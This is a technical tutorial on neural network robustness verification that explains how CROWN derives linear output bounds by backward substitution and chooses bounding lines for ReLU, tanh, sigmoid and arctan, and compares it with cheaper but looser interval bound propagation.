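# CROWN bound propagation for general activation functions and its cost compared with interval bound propagation

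## Bounding a network's output over a set of inputs, and the interval method

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, including untested ones. Much of it depends on calculating lower and upper bounds on the network's outputs over that set. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, calculates these bounds by carrying linear expressions through the network. Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses only a lower and an upper number for each neuron. IBP needs much less computation than CROWN, but its bounds are usually much looser.

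Researchers want such bounds mainly because classifiers are fragile. A change too small for a person to notice can alter the class that a network assigns to a picture, and researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Bollig (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* why robustness to such changes suits mathematical proof. Formally defining which pictures show a dog is nearly impossible, and such a definition would largely remove the need for the network. But "no small change to this picture alters the answer" is an exact statement that a computer can check.

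### What the problem asks for

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function σ to every entry of the result:

layer output = σ(Wx + b)

Each entry belongs to one neuron, and the weighted sum plus bias that enters σ is that neuron's pre-activation. Zhang and colleagues focus on four activation functions: ReLU, which is max(y, 0); tanh; the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−y)); and arctan. In their setting, the last layer has no activation function. Convolutional layers fit the same formula, with many of the weights set to zero. Without σ, the network would reduce to one matrix multiplication plus a bias, and exact bounds would be easy to compute, so the difficulty comes from the activation functions.

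A classifier has one output, or score, per class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The perturbation set is the set of inputs over which a bound must hold. It is usually an ℓp ball of radius ε around a given input x₀, which contains all x with ‖x − x₀‖p ≤ ε. For p = ∞, each coordinate can change by at most ε, independently of the others. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, for example, each pixel can become lighter or darker by up to 0.1. For p = 2, the ball limits the straight-line distance from x₀, and for p = 1, it limits the sum of the absolute changes.

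Let t be the correct class and j any other class. The margin between them is the difference of their scores, f_t(x) − f_j(x). If every margin stays above zero throughout the perturbation set, no input in the set changes the prediction. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) calls this property local robustness. It can be proved by showing that a lower bound on each margin over the set is positive.

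A bound is sound if no input in the perturbation set can violate it. It is tight if it lies close to the true extreme value, and loose if it lies far away. A sound bound can be arbitrarily loose. For example, a lower bound of minus one billion on the margin is sound for most networks but too loose to be useful. A sound lower bound above zero proves that the margin is positive for every input in the set. A lower bound below zero is inconclusive, because the network may fail on some input or the bound may be loose.

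Certified radius and verified error are two measures of how well a method performs. The certified radius of an input is the largest ε for which the method proves that the predicted class cannot change. It can never exceed the distance to the nearest input that does change the class, which Zhang and colleagues call the minimum adversarial distortion. For a given input, a larger certified radius means a tighter method. Verified error is the percentage of test inputs for which the method fails to prove a correct, unchanging prediction. It includes inputs that the network misclassifies, inputs whose predicted class some perturbation changes, and inputs that are safe but for which the bound is too loose to prove it. Two methods can therefore report different verified errors for the same network, but neither verified error can be lower than the true worst-case error.

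The same calculation is used outside image classification. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) consider a machine controlled by a neural network, whose present state lies somewhere in a box. They look for a second box that is certain to contain the machine's next state. Repeating the step gives guaranteed bounds on where the machine can go.

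### Why attacks and exact solvers do not suffice

An alternative to bounding the output is to attack the network by searching the perturbation set for an input that changes the class, typically by following the gradient of the scores. This search can miss such an input even when one exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran a standard gradient attack on a small convolutional network and an image of a handwritten eight, with ε = 0.1, for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points. The network still classified the worst perturbed image the attack found as an eight. Exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same ε that the network classified as a two. An attack therefore gives only an upper limit on the network's robustness, while a sound bound gives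 a guaranteed lower limit.

Exhaustive search gives the right answer, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A ReLU neuron is either active, passing its pre-activation on unchanged, or inactive, with output zero. If we fix which neurons are active, the network is a linear function and linear programming can find its extremes. However, n ReLU neurons have up to 2ⁿ such combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built an exact solver, *Reluplex*, that avoids most of these cases in practice, but it could still need several hours for one input to a network of that size.

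Better programming is unlikely to remove the obstacle. Katz and colleagues argued that the ReLU verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Their proof that the problem belongs to NP relied on guessing a violating input, but did not show that one with a short description must exist. Their encoding of true and false as real numbers was also faulty. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired both flaws in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness even for ReLU networks four neurons wide whose only input is one number between 0 and 1.

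Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. They also considered the brute-force method of listing every region of input space on which the network is linear. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons per hidden layer can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) such regions, and they showed that this method is essentially the best possible, assuming a standard conjecture about how long logical satisfiability problems take. Unless P = NP, every fast and sound method of computing bounds must be loose on some networks, so it is more useful to ask how loose a method is on the networks that people care about.

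Exact answers are even harder to compute for smooth activation functions. For tanh and the sigmoid, Isac, Zohar and Barrett (2023) showed in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that asking whether any algorithm always answers correctly is equivalent to a then-open question from the logician Alfred Tarski about arithmetic with the exponential function. For arctan, *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports that exact verification is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Sound bounds avoid these difficulties because they do not have to be exact.

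### The interval rule

IBP gives every neuron a lower and an upper number and pushes the pairs through the network one layer at a time. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie in known intervals. Write c for the vector of their centres and r for the vector of their radii, half the width of each interval. Then the pre-activations of the layer lie between

Wc + b − |W|r  and  Wc + b + |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The reason is simple. Input i can move away from its centre by at most rᵢ in either direction, so through a weight w it can shift the sum by at most |w|rᵢ, and in the worst case all the shifts point the same way.

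The next step applies the activation function σ to each interval [l, u]. ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid and arctan never decrease, so the new interval is [σ(l), σ(u)]. For a function that decreases and then increases, such as GELU, the new interval runs from the function's minimum over [l, u] to its maximum. The new intervals are the inputs to the next layer. If the network's input set is an ℓ∞ ball, it already consists of one interval per coordinate, centred on that coordinate of x₀ with radius ε. For other norms, the simplest method is to enclose the ball in the same box, which is sound but loose. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the corners of the box are at a Euclidean distance of 28ε from x₀, which is 28 times the radius of the ℓ2 ball.

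A small network from Bollig's notes illustrates the rule. It computes the larger of two numbers using three hidden ReLU neurons with pre-activations x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂. Its output is the first neuron plus the second minus the third. If both inputs range over [0, 1], each has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The pre-activations then have centres 0, 0.5 and −0.5 and radii 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives the intervals [−1, 1], [0, 1] and [−1, 0]. ReLU turns these into [0, 1], [0, 1] and [0, 0], so the output interval is [0, 2]. The true range is [0, 1], so the lower bound is exact but the upper bound is twice the true maximum.

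The rule is attractive because it needs little computation. Each layer takes two matrix products, one with W and one with |W|, so bounding the whole network takes about as much computation as two forward passes, where a forward pass is one ordinary evaluation of the network on one input. The centre-and-radius form keeps the computation this low, since Gowal and colleagues count four products when the same step uses the lower and upper ends directly.

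Interval arithmetic is decades older than its use on neural networks. In abstract interpretation, a theory first developed for analysing computer programs, the same method is called the box domain. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) brought it into the training of networks in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, as one of several domains that trade precision against speed. In the same year, Gowal and colleagues named the method interval bound propagation and showed that training a network specifically to have small interval bounds could make those bounds useful, although they are often loose on arbitrary networks.

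### Where the looseness comes from

For a single layer fed by a box, nothing goes wrong: each neuron's interval is its exact range, because some corner of the box reaches each end. The loss comes at the next layer, which treats the intervals as if every combination of values inside them could occur. The shortest example has one input and two neurons:

x lies in [−1, 1], neuron A = x, neuron B = x, output = A − B.
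Intervals: [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. Truth: x − x = 0.

Both neuron intervals are exact, but the output interval is far too wide because it allows A = 1 and B = −1 together, which no value of x can produce. The interval method has the same problem on Bollig's network. Its first hidden neuron reaches 1 only when x₂ = 0 and its second only when x₂ = 1, but the interval rule adds the two maxima.

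The bounds get looser with depth. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the "wrapping effect", long known in interval arithmetic. If a layer rotates a square of possible values by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the tilted square has sides √2 times as long. A second such layer rotates that box, and the upright box around the result has sides twice the original length, even though two 45-degree rotations map the original square onto itself. After ten layers, the box is 32 times too wide in each direction.

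A partial remedy in the last layer takes little computation. The plain interval bound on a margin subtracts the largest possible score of the wrong class from the smallest possible score of the right one, which repeats the mistake of treating A and B as independent in A − B. Gowal and colleagues fold the subtraction into the final weight matrix before inserting any intervals. Suppose a hidden neuron h lies in [0, 1], the correct class scores 3h + 1 and its rival scores 2h. The separate intervals are [1, 4] and [0, 2], so the margin bound is 1 − 2 = −1, which is too low to prove that the correct class wins. Subtracting first gives a margin of h + 1, which is at least 1 and proves that it does. This works because there is no activation function between the last hidden layer and the scores.

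CROWN carries the same idea back through the earlier layers by bounding each activation function below and above with straight lines. A bound on an output then remains a linear expression in the neurons of earlier layers and finally in the inputs, so terms such as x − x cancel before CROWN substitutes the input ranges. But this expression has a coefficient for every neuron in a layer, whereas an interval has only two numbers, and CROWN must rebuild the expression for each quantity it bounds. Tracking the links between neurons therefore makes CROWN slower than IBP, and the choice between them depends on how much accuracy the extra time gains.

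## How CROWN derives pre-activation bounds by backward substitution

CROWN starts from an output of the network, such as a class score, and works back to the input one layer at a time.

For a network with m layers, let z^(k) be the output of layer k, with z^(0) = x. The pre-activations of layer k are

y^(k) = W^(k) z^(k−1) + b^(k),

and each hidden layer applies σ to them, so z^(k) = σ(y^(k)). The last layer has no activation function, so the network's outputs f(x) are the pre-activations y^(m). If we cut the network off at a hidden layer, the pre-activations of that layer become the outputs of a shorter network. Any method for bounding outputs therefore also bounds hidden pre-activations, and CROWN needs both.

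### Replacing one layer of activations with lines

Suppose that for each hidden neuron we already know an interval [l, u] that contains its pre-activation for every input in the perturbation set. Zhang and colleagues assume two bounding lines for each neuron,

h_L(y) = α_L(y + β_L)  and  h_U(y) = α_U(y + β_U),

with h_L(y) ≤ σ(y) ≤ h_U(y) for all y in [l, u]. The slopes α and shifts β can differ from neuron to neuron, and their choice depends on the activation function and on l and u. Outside [l, u] the lines may cross σ, which does no harm because the pre-activation never goes there. Zhang and colleagues take the slopes to be non-negative for simplicity, but the method also works with negative ones. A horizontal line at a height other than zero does not fit the form α(y + β), and a slope close to zero causes numerical trouble. The code that CROWN's first author published, Zhang (2018), in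 *bound_crown.py*, avoids both problems by storing each line's slope and intercept.

Output j of the network is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer:

f_j(x) = Σᵢ W_ji^(m) σ(yᵢ^(m−1)) + b_j^(m).

To bound this sum from above, we replace each activation with a line that never makes its term smaller. We use h_U if the weight is non-negative and h_L if it is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. For example, 2σ(y₁) − 3σ(y₂) is at most 2h_U(y₁) − 3h_L(y₂). For a lower bound, we use h_L for non-negative weights and h_U for negative ones.

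The bound is now linear in the pre-activations y^(m−1). We substitute W^(m−1) z^(m−2) + b^(m−1) for them and collect terms, which gives a weighted sum of the activations z^(m−2) plus a constant. This has the same form as the expression for f_j, but with one layer fewer, so we can repeat the step. After m − 1 steps, the bound is linear in the input alone.

The upper bound is sound because replacing activations with lines can only raise the expression's value, and replacing pre-activations with the weighted sums that define them leaves it unchanged. All the looseness therefore comes from the gaps between the activation functions and their lines.

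### The recursion and the linear bounds it produces

For a fixed output j, let Λ^(k) be a row of coefficients with one entry per neuron in layer k. The recursion starts at the output with Λ^(m) equal to 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Then, for k = m, m − 1, …, 1,

Λ^(k−1) = (Λ^(k) W^(k)) ⊙ λ^(k−1),

where ⊙ multiplies two rows entry by entry. The product Λ^(k) W^(k) gives the coefficient of each activation in layer k − 1. The row λ^(k−1) contains the slopes of the lines that replace those activations: α_U where the coefficient is non-negative and α_L where it is negative. The input has no activation function, so λ^(0) consists of ones.

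The same signs pick the shifts. Let Δ^(k) be the column of the chosen β_U and β_L for layer k, with Δ^(m) = 0. Theorem 3.2 of Zhang and colleagues states that every x in the perturbation set satisfies f_j^L(x) ≤ f_j(x) ≤ f_j^U(x), where

f_j^U(x) = Λ^(0) x + Σₖ Λ^(k) (b^(k) + Δ^(k)),

and k runs from 1 to m. The sum collects the constants that each layer contributes. The lower bound f_j^L has the same form, with coefficients Ω^(k) and shifts Θ^(k) that come from the same recursion with the two lines exchanged.

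Later papers often write the recursion above with the slopes in diagonal matrices. Li and colleagues, for instance, split a row of coefficients A into its positive part A⁺ and its negative part A⁻. One step of the upper bound then turns A into (A⁺D_U + A⁻D_L)W, where D_U and D_L have the slopes of the upper and lower lines on their diagonals.

CROWN chooses the line for each neuron by the sign of its accumulated coefficient, which can differ from the sign of any single weight. A hidden neuron may raise a score along one path through the network and lower it along another. The matrix product adds up these effects before CROWN chooses a line. If they cancel, the coefficient is zero and the neuron drops out of the bound. Interval arithmetic cannot cancel effects across paths in this way.

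The accumulated coefficients also differ between outputs. The bound on one score may use a neuron's upper line while the bound on another uses its lower line, so each output needs its own row of coefficients. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) points out that even an upper bound on a single score usually depends on some lower lines, because some coefficients are negative.

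### From a linear bound to a number

To turn f_j^U into a number, CROWN finds its maximum over the perturbation set. For an ℓp ball, write x = x₀ + εv, where ‖v‖p ≤ 1. The part of the bound that depends on v is εΛ^(0)v, and the largest value of Λ^(0)v over all such v is, by definition, the dual norm of Λ^(0). The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Corollary 3.3 of Zhang and colleagues therefore gives the bounds

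upper: f_j^U(x₀) + ε‖Λ^(0)‖q  and  lower: f_j^L(x₀) − ε‖Ω^(0)‖q.

For p = ∞, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients, because every coordinate can move by ε in its worst direction at once. For p = 1, it is the largest absolute coefficient, because the worst perturbation changes only that coefficient's coordinate, by the full ε. For p = 2, it is the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector.

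These formulas are exact for the linear functions and need no optimisation solver. With them, CROWN also does not have to enclose an ℓ2 ball in a much larger box.

Other perturbation sets need only a different last step. If each input has its own interval, a linear function is minimized by setting inputs with positive coefficients to the lower ends of their intervals and inputs with negative coefficients to the upper ends. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) also covers sentences in which an attacker may replace up to a fixed number of words with listed synonyms. The linear bound is a sum with one term per word. For each word in turn, the paper's algorithm compares keeping the word with substituting the synonym that has the lowest term, and it records the lowest total so far for each number of replacements.

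### The order of work

So far we have assumed that the interval [l, u] of every hidden neuron is known. CROWN has to compute these intermediate bounds itself, layer by layer from the first, because the lines that bound each neuron's activation function depend on them.

The pre-activations of layer 1 are linear in the input, so the dual-norm formula gives their exact ranges. These ranges determine the lines for layer 1. CROWN then treats layer 2 as the output of a two-layer network and substitutes backward through layer 1 to bound its pre-activations. These bounds determine the lines for layer 2. CROWN repeats this step for each later layer, ending with the network's output. In the pseudocode below, A has one row for each neuron of the layer that CROWN is bounding.

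```
Input:   weights W^(1)…W^(m), biases b^(1)…b^(m),
         centre x₀, radius ε, norm p
Output:  lower and upper bounds on every network output

 1  choose q so that 1/p + 1/q = 1
 2  for k = 1 to m:                  (treat layer k as the output)
 3      A ← W^(k);  c ← b^(k)
 4      for i = k−1 down to 1:       (substitute backward)
 5          for each row r of A and each neuron s of layer i:
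 6              if A[r,s] ≥ 0:  (α, β) ← upper line of neuron s
 7              otherwise:      (α, β) ← lower line of neuron s
 8              A[r,s] ← α · A[r,s]
 9              c[r] ← c[r] + A[r,s] · (β + b^(i)[s])
10          A ← A W^(i)
11      u^(k) ← A x₀ + c + ε · (ℓq norm of each row of A)
12      repeat lines 3 to 10 with upper and lower lines exchanged
13      l^(k) ← A x₀ + c − ε · (ℓq norm of each row of A)
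14      if k < m:  draw the lines of layer k from l^(k) and u^(k)
15  return l^(m) and u^(m)
```

Zhang's code follows this order. It keeps the lines of earlier layers in memory, so each new layer adds only one set of lines. When the backward loop ends, the code bounds the remaining linear expression as a single-layer network.

CROWN therefore processes the layers in order from input to output, and for each layer it substitutes backward all the way to the input. These repeated backward passes for the hidden layers take most of the computing time.

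The theorem gives sound bounds for any intermediate intervals that contain the true pre-activations, whether or not they come from CROWN, although wider intervals usually lead to looser lines. A faster variant can therefore compute the intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic and substitute backward only once, from the output. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the backward method in this form. Researchers call this hybrid CROWN-IBP when they use it to train networks.

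Current software combines interval arithmetic with backward substitution. Luna, a C++ program by LeCates and Wu, first runs interval arithmetic through the whole network, then tightens some of the intermediate bounds with backward passes. It skips any ReLU neuron that is always active or always inactive over its interval, because the neuron's line already coincides with the function and a narrower interval would not improve it. It also skips the first linear layer, where the intervals are already exact for a box of inputs. Finally, it runs a backward pass from the output.

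### Searching for the certified radius

The procedure above works for one fixed ε. It certifies the prediction of class c against class t when its lower bound on f_c exceeds its upper bound on f_t. We want the largest ε for which this holds.

The formulas contain the term ε‖Λ^(0)‖q, which might suggest that we could simply solve for ε. However, the coefficients also depend on ε. A larger perturbation set widens the intermediate bounds, which moves the lines, which changes Λ and Ω. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a binary search:

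1. Choose a starting value of ε.
2. Compute all intermediate and output bounds for that ε.
3. If the bounds certify the prediction, increase ε. Otherwise, decrease it.
4. Repeat until the gap between the largest ε that worked and the smallest that failed is below a chosen tolerance.

Each trial repeats the full computation because any of the lines may have changed. For each rival class t, the result is a radius within which no perturbation changes the prediction to t. The certified radius of the input is the smallest of these radii.

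Every successful trial is a proof for its own ε and for every smaller one, since the smaller balls lie inside the larger one. The search is therefore sound wherever it stops. It may miss a larger radius that CROWN could certify, because the computed bounds do not always get worse as ε grows. In a deep ReLU network, a small increase in ε can switch a neuron's lower line from slope 1 to slope 0, which sometimes improves the final bound.

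Exact verification can use the same kind of search. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains that bisection can find the true minimum distortion if each trial uses a solver that always finds an adversarial example when one exists. Replacing the solver with CROWN makes each trial much faster, but the search then yields only a lower bound on that distortion.

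### Bounding the margin directly

As with intervals, bounding the margin f_c − f_t directly is more accurate than comparing a lower bound on f_c with an upper bound on f_t, because those two bounds may correspond to different inputs. Folding the subtraction into the last layer makes the margin a single output. Its weights are row c of W^(m) minus row t, and its bias is the bias for c minus the bias for t.

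At the last hidden layer, bounding the margin directly can give a tighter bound than bounding the two scores separately. Suppose a neuron's activation lies between h_L and h_U, and the neuron has weight a towards the correct class and weight b towards the rival, with a ≥ b ≥ 0. If we bound the scores separately, the neuron contributes a·h_L − b·h_U to the lower bound on the margin, which assumes that the same activation is as low as possible for one class and as high as possible for the other. If we bound the margin directly, the neuron's weight is a − b and it contributes (a − b)·h_L, which is higher by b(h_U − h_L). For other signs of a and b, the direct bound is also at least as good at this layer.

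Bounding the difference between the two scores directly also helps at the input. CROWN then subtracts ε times the dual norm of one combined row, in which coefficients that the two scores share can cancel, instead of ε times the sum of two dual norms, one for each score.

The difference can decide whether a proof succeeds. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) works through a small ReLU network where separate bounds put the margin between −1 and 5.5, which doesn't rule out a change of class. The direct bound puts it between 1 and 4, so the margin is always positive and the class never changes.

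After the subtraction, interval arithmetic substitutes the intervals of the last hidden layer, whereas CROWN substitutes backward through the network to the input, so terms can cancel at every layer. Luna converts the user's specification into a matrix with one row for each condition on the outputs and appends it to the network as a final linear layer. A row with 1 for the correct class, −1 for a competing class and 0 elsewhere gives the margin between them.

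### Fast-Lin and DeepPoly

CROWN grew out of Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues published earlier in 2018 for ReLU networks only. Fast-Lin gives both lines of an unstable neuron the same slope:

(u/(u − l))·y  ≤  ReLU(y)  ≤  (u/(u − l))·(y − l).

With equal slopes, the sign of a coefficient no longer affects the slope, only the constant. One diagonal matrix D^(k) per layer therefore serves every output and both directions, and the recursion becomes

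A^(k−1) = A^(k) W^(k) D^(k−1).

The upper and lower bounds on an output then have the same input coefficients (Λ^(0) = Ω^(0)), so they are parallel and differ by a constant. From the definitions of Weng and colleagues, this constant is the sum of |A_jr^(k)|·|l_r^(k)| over all unstable neurons r in all hidden layers k.

CROWN lets the upper and lower bounding lines have different slopes. This requires separate coefficients for the upper and lower bounds, but lets each line fit the function more closely. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of CROWN's improvement over Fast-Lin to this flexibility. Different slopes also help with curved functions such as tanh, for which the best lines above and below are usually not parallel.

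DeepPoly, a system by Singh and colleagues, uses nearly the same procedure but derives it from abstract interpretation, the theory of program analysis that also supplied the box domain. It treats the network as a program that assigns variables in sequence, with separate variables for each neuron's pre-activation and activation. For every variable, it stores a numerical interval and one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier variables. To compute the interval, it replaces variables with their linear bounds until only constants remain. When computing a lower bound, it substitutes a variable's lower bound if the coefficient is positive and its upper bound if the coefficient is negative, as CROWN does. LeCates and Wu treat the two analyses as equivalent.

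Singh and colleagues also explain why they use only one line on each side. An unstable ReLU neuron has two natural lower bounds, 0 and y, and using both would describe it more accurately. But substitution would have to consider every combination, so a lower bound with n positive coefficients on such neurons would become 2ⁿ lower bounds after a single layer. With one line on each side, there is always only one expression to carry back.

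Singh and colleagues note that backward substitution can also stop at any layer and insert the numerical intervals there, or run in full for only some neurons. Stopping immediately inserts the previous layer's intervals, which is the interval rule, while continuing to the input gives DeepPoly or CROWN. In their example network, stopping immediately bounds one hidden neuron by [0, 4], while full substitution gives [0, 3].

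The proof of Theorem 3.2 assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to remain sound under floating-point arithmetic and criticised Fast-Lin for lacking this guarantee. LeCates and Wu write that Luna, like other leading verification tools, still guarantees its bounds only up to rounding error. A margin barely above zero is therefore weaker evidence than it would be under exact arithmetic.

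### Extending the recursion to any computation graph

Theorem 3.2 covers networks in which each layer feeds only the next. Many modern networks are built differently. In a residual network, for example, a layer's output is also added in at a later layer. Before 2020, researchers derived and programmed the bounds anew for each such architecture. Xu and colleagues replaced this work with a general algorithm and released it as the library auto_LiRPA. LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, their term for the family of methods that includes CROWN.

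The algorithm works on a computation graph, whose nodes are the inputs and the individual operations, such as a matrix product, an addition or a ReLU. An arrow runs from each node to every operation that uses its value. Let h_i(x) be the value at node i and let o be the output node. The algorithm keeps a coefficient matrix A_i for every node and a constant d such that

Σᵢ A_i h_i(x) + d  ≤  h_o(x)

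for every x in the perturbation set. A second set of matrices does the same for the upper bound. At the start, A_o is the identity matrix and everything else is zero, so the inequality just states that h_o(x) ≤ h_o(x).

Each step removes one node i from the sum by replacing A_i h_i(x) with a linear lower bound in terms of the nodes that feed i. The algorithm adds the bound's coefficients to the matrices of those nodes, adds its constant to d, and sets A_i to zero. The inequality still holds because the replacement can only lower the left-hand side. When only input nodes have non-zero matrices, the result is a linear bound in the input. Xu and colleagues prove soundness with the same argument. For a network without branches, the steps are the same as CROWN's.

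When the network branches, the order of the steps matters. If a node feeds two later operations, its coefficient is the sum of a contribution from each, and the sign of that sum determines which line the algorithm uses. The algorithm therefore counts how many of the operations that use each node are still unprocessed, and it processes the node only when that count reaches zero. If the two contributions cancel, the node disappears from the bound, as in the layered case.

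Each type of operation needs its own replacement rule:

- For a linear operation with matrix W and bias b, the new coefficients are A_i W and the new constant is A_i b. This rule is exact.
- For an activation function, the rule is CROWN's choice between two lines according to sign.
- For a product of two variable quantities, the rule uses planes in place of lines. If x ≥ l_x and y ≥ l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0, which rearranges to xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

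The rule for products makes it possible to bound Transformers, which multiply computed quantities by each other. It also allows the weights to vary, and Xu and colleagues used this to bound how much a network's training loss can change when its weights move within a small ball.

The algorithm finds intermediate bounds as before, treating each node as the output of the part of the graph that leads to it. The recursion ends at the inputs, whose ranges are known. Interval arithmetic can again supply the intermediate ranges with less computation, and so can a forward version of the method, which starts at the inputs and bounds each node directly by linear functions of them. But the forward version fixes a node's linear bounds before accounting for how later operations use the node. If two later neurons both copy a hidden activation and the output subtracts one copy from the other, the forward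 version computes the output's lower bound by subtracting the activation's upper bound from its lower bound, while the backward version adds the activation's coefficients and gets zero.

Li and colleagues compare the backward pass to backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients. Both start at the output and work backward through the graph, applying a simple rule at each node. Backpropagation multiplies by the derivative at one input, whereas CROWN multiplies by the slope of a line that bounds the activation function over a range of inputs. The bounds are differentiable, so a training procedure can adjust a network's weights to improve them. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses the pass inside branch and bound, which splits a verification problem into smaller cases and bounds each one.

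The current version of the software has rules for division, powers, sines and cosines, the softmax function and many other operations. It can also add nodes to the graph that compute the network's derivatives, and bound those derivatives with the same algorithm. To support a new operation, a programmer only has to supply linear bounds that hold over a given range of its inputs.

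## Choosing bounding lines for ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and other activations

Backward substitution works with any activation function, as long as we know one line below the function and one line above it on each neuron's pre-activation range [l, u]. Extending CROWN to a new function therefore requires only a rule for computing these two lines from l and u.

Many pairs of lines are valid on the same range, and some give much tighter bounds than others. Zhang and colleagues choose the lines based on the signs of l and u, because ReLU changes slope at zero and tanh, sigmoid and arctan change curvature there. Dividing the ranges at other points may make sense for other functions.

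### ReLU and the adaptive rule

If l ≥ 0, ReLU(y) equals y on the whole range, so both lines are y. If u ≤ 0, both lines are 0. Neither case adds any error, so in a ReLU network all of CROWN's looseness comes from unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u.

For an unstable neuron, the upper line is the chord, which joins the function's values at the two ends of the range:

h_U(y) = u(y − l)/(u − l).

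When l < 0 < u, the chord is the tightest upper line for ReLU. Any valid upper line must be at least 0 at l and at least u at u, so it cannot lie below the chord anywhere between them.

Zhang and colleagues use h_L(y) = ay as the lower line, where a can be any number from 0 to 1. The line matches ReLU for negative y when a = 0 and for positive y when a = 1. For values of a in between, it touches ReLU only at zero. No slope is best on the whole range, so CROWN needs a way to choose a.

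The adaptive rule sets a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. Its purpose is to minimise the area between the lower line and the function. That area is a triangle on each side of zero, and the two together come to

(a·l² + (1 − a)·u²)/2.

This expression is linear in a, so its minimum is at a = 0 or a = 1. On the range [−1, 3], for example, slope 1 leaves an area of 0.5 and slope 0 leaves 4.5. Fast-Lin, which gives the lower line the slope of the chord, uses slope 0.75 and leaves an area of 1.5.

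A small area does not guarantee a tight bound on the network's output. Paulsen and Wang (2022) note in *LinSyn* that the ideal measure would be the width of the final output interval, but this depends on every neuron in the network and is impractical to compute. Researchers therefore usually use a measure that can be computed for one neuron at a time. The adaptive rule can choose a poor lower line because it does not account for how later layers use the neuron. On [−1, 3] its lower line falls to −1, although ReLU is never negative, and in some networks this makes CROWN's bound looser than the interval bound.

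The same reasoning applies to other functions made of two straight pieces. For the absolute value on a range that includes zero, the upper line is again the chord. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) gives the lower lines as αy, with α from −1 to 1. The area between the upper and lower lines is smallest at α = 1 if u > |l| and at α = −1 if u < |l|.

### Tanh, sigmoid and arctan

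These three functions are S-shaped. To the left of zero they are convex, which means that their slope increases, and to the right they are concave, which means that it decreases. A chord lies above a convex curve and below a concave one, while a tangent lies below a convex curve and above a concave one. The rules of Zhang and colleagues follow from this:

- **Positive range (l ≥ 0):** the upper line is the tangent at any point d in [l, u], and the lower line is the chord.
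- **Negative range (u ≤ 0):** the upper line is the chord, and the lower line is the tangent at any point d in [l, u].
- **Mixed range (l < 0 < u):** the upper line passes through the left end point (l, σ(l)) and touches the curve at some d ≥ 0. The lower line passes through the right end point (u, σ(u)) and touches the curve at some d ≤ 0.

When the range [l, u] is entirely positive or entirely negative, the tangent point d is a free choice. The midpoint gives the smallest area between the tangent line and the curve. This is because the area under a line over [l, u] is the width of the range times the line's height at the midpoint, and the tangent at the midpoint touches the curve there.

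On a mixed range, the touching point of the upper line has to satisfy

σ′(d) = (σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l),

where σ′ is the derivative of σ. The right-hand side is the slope of the line from the left end point to the curve at d. There is no simple formula for d, but a binary search finds it quickly: to the left of the solution the curve is steeper than this line, and to the right it is flatter.

For tanh on [−1, 2], the upper line meets the curve at y = −1 and is tangent to it at about 0.46, with slope 0.82. The lower line meets the curve at y = 2 and is tangent to it at about −0.77, with slope 0.58. The lower line is still close to tanh at y = −1, but the upper line is far above it at y = 2, where the line reaches 1.69 and tanh is only 0.96.

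The touching point can lie outside the range. On [−1, 0.3], the upper line would still touch tanh at 0.46, because that point depends only on the left end. In such cases, Zhang and colleagues use the chord instead. The slope from the left end point to the curve rises until 0.46, so the curve up to 0.3 lies on or below the chord. The tangent would also be sound, but it lies higher. Similarly, the lower line becomes the chord if its touching point is at or below l.

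Zhang's code handles all three functions with one shared routine, which needs only the function and its derivative. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, these curved functions took about 20% more computing time than ReLU. They also say that similar rules are easy to derive for leaky ReLU, ELU and softplus.

### Parabolas instead of lines

Zhang and colleagues also describe a variant of CROWN that adds a term ηy² to each bounding line. The resulting parabola can fit a bend in the activation function more closely than a line can. For example, on the range [−1, 1], the area between ReLU and any lower bounding line ay is 0.5. The parabola y(y + 1)/2 is also a lower bound on this range, and it reduces the area to 1/6.

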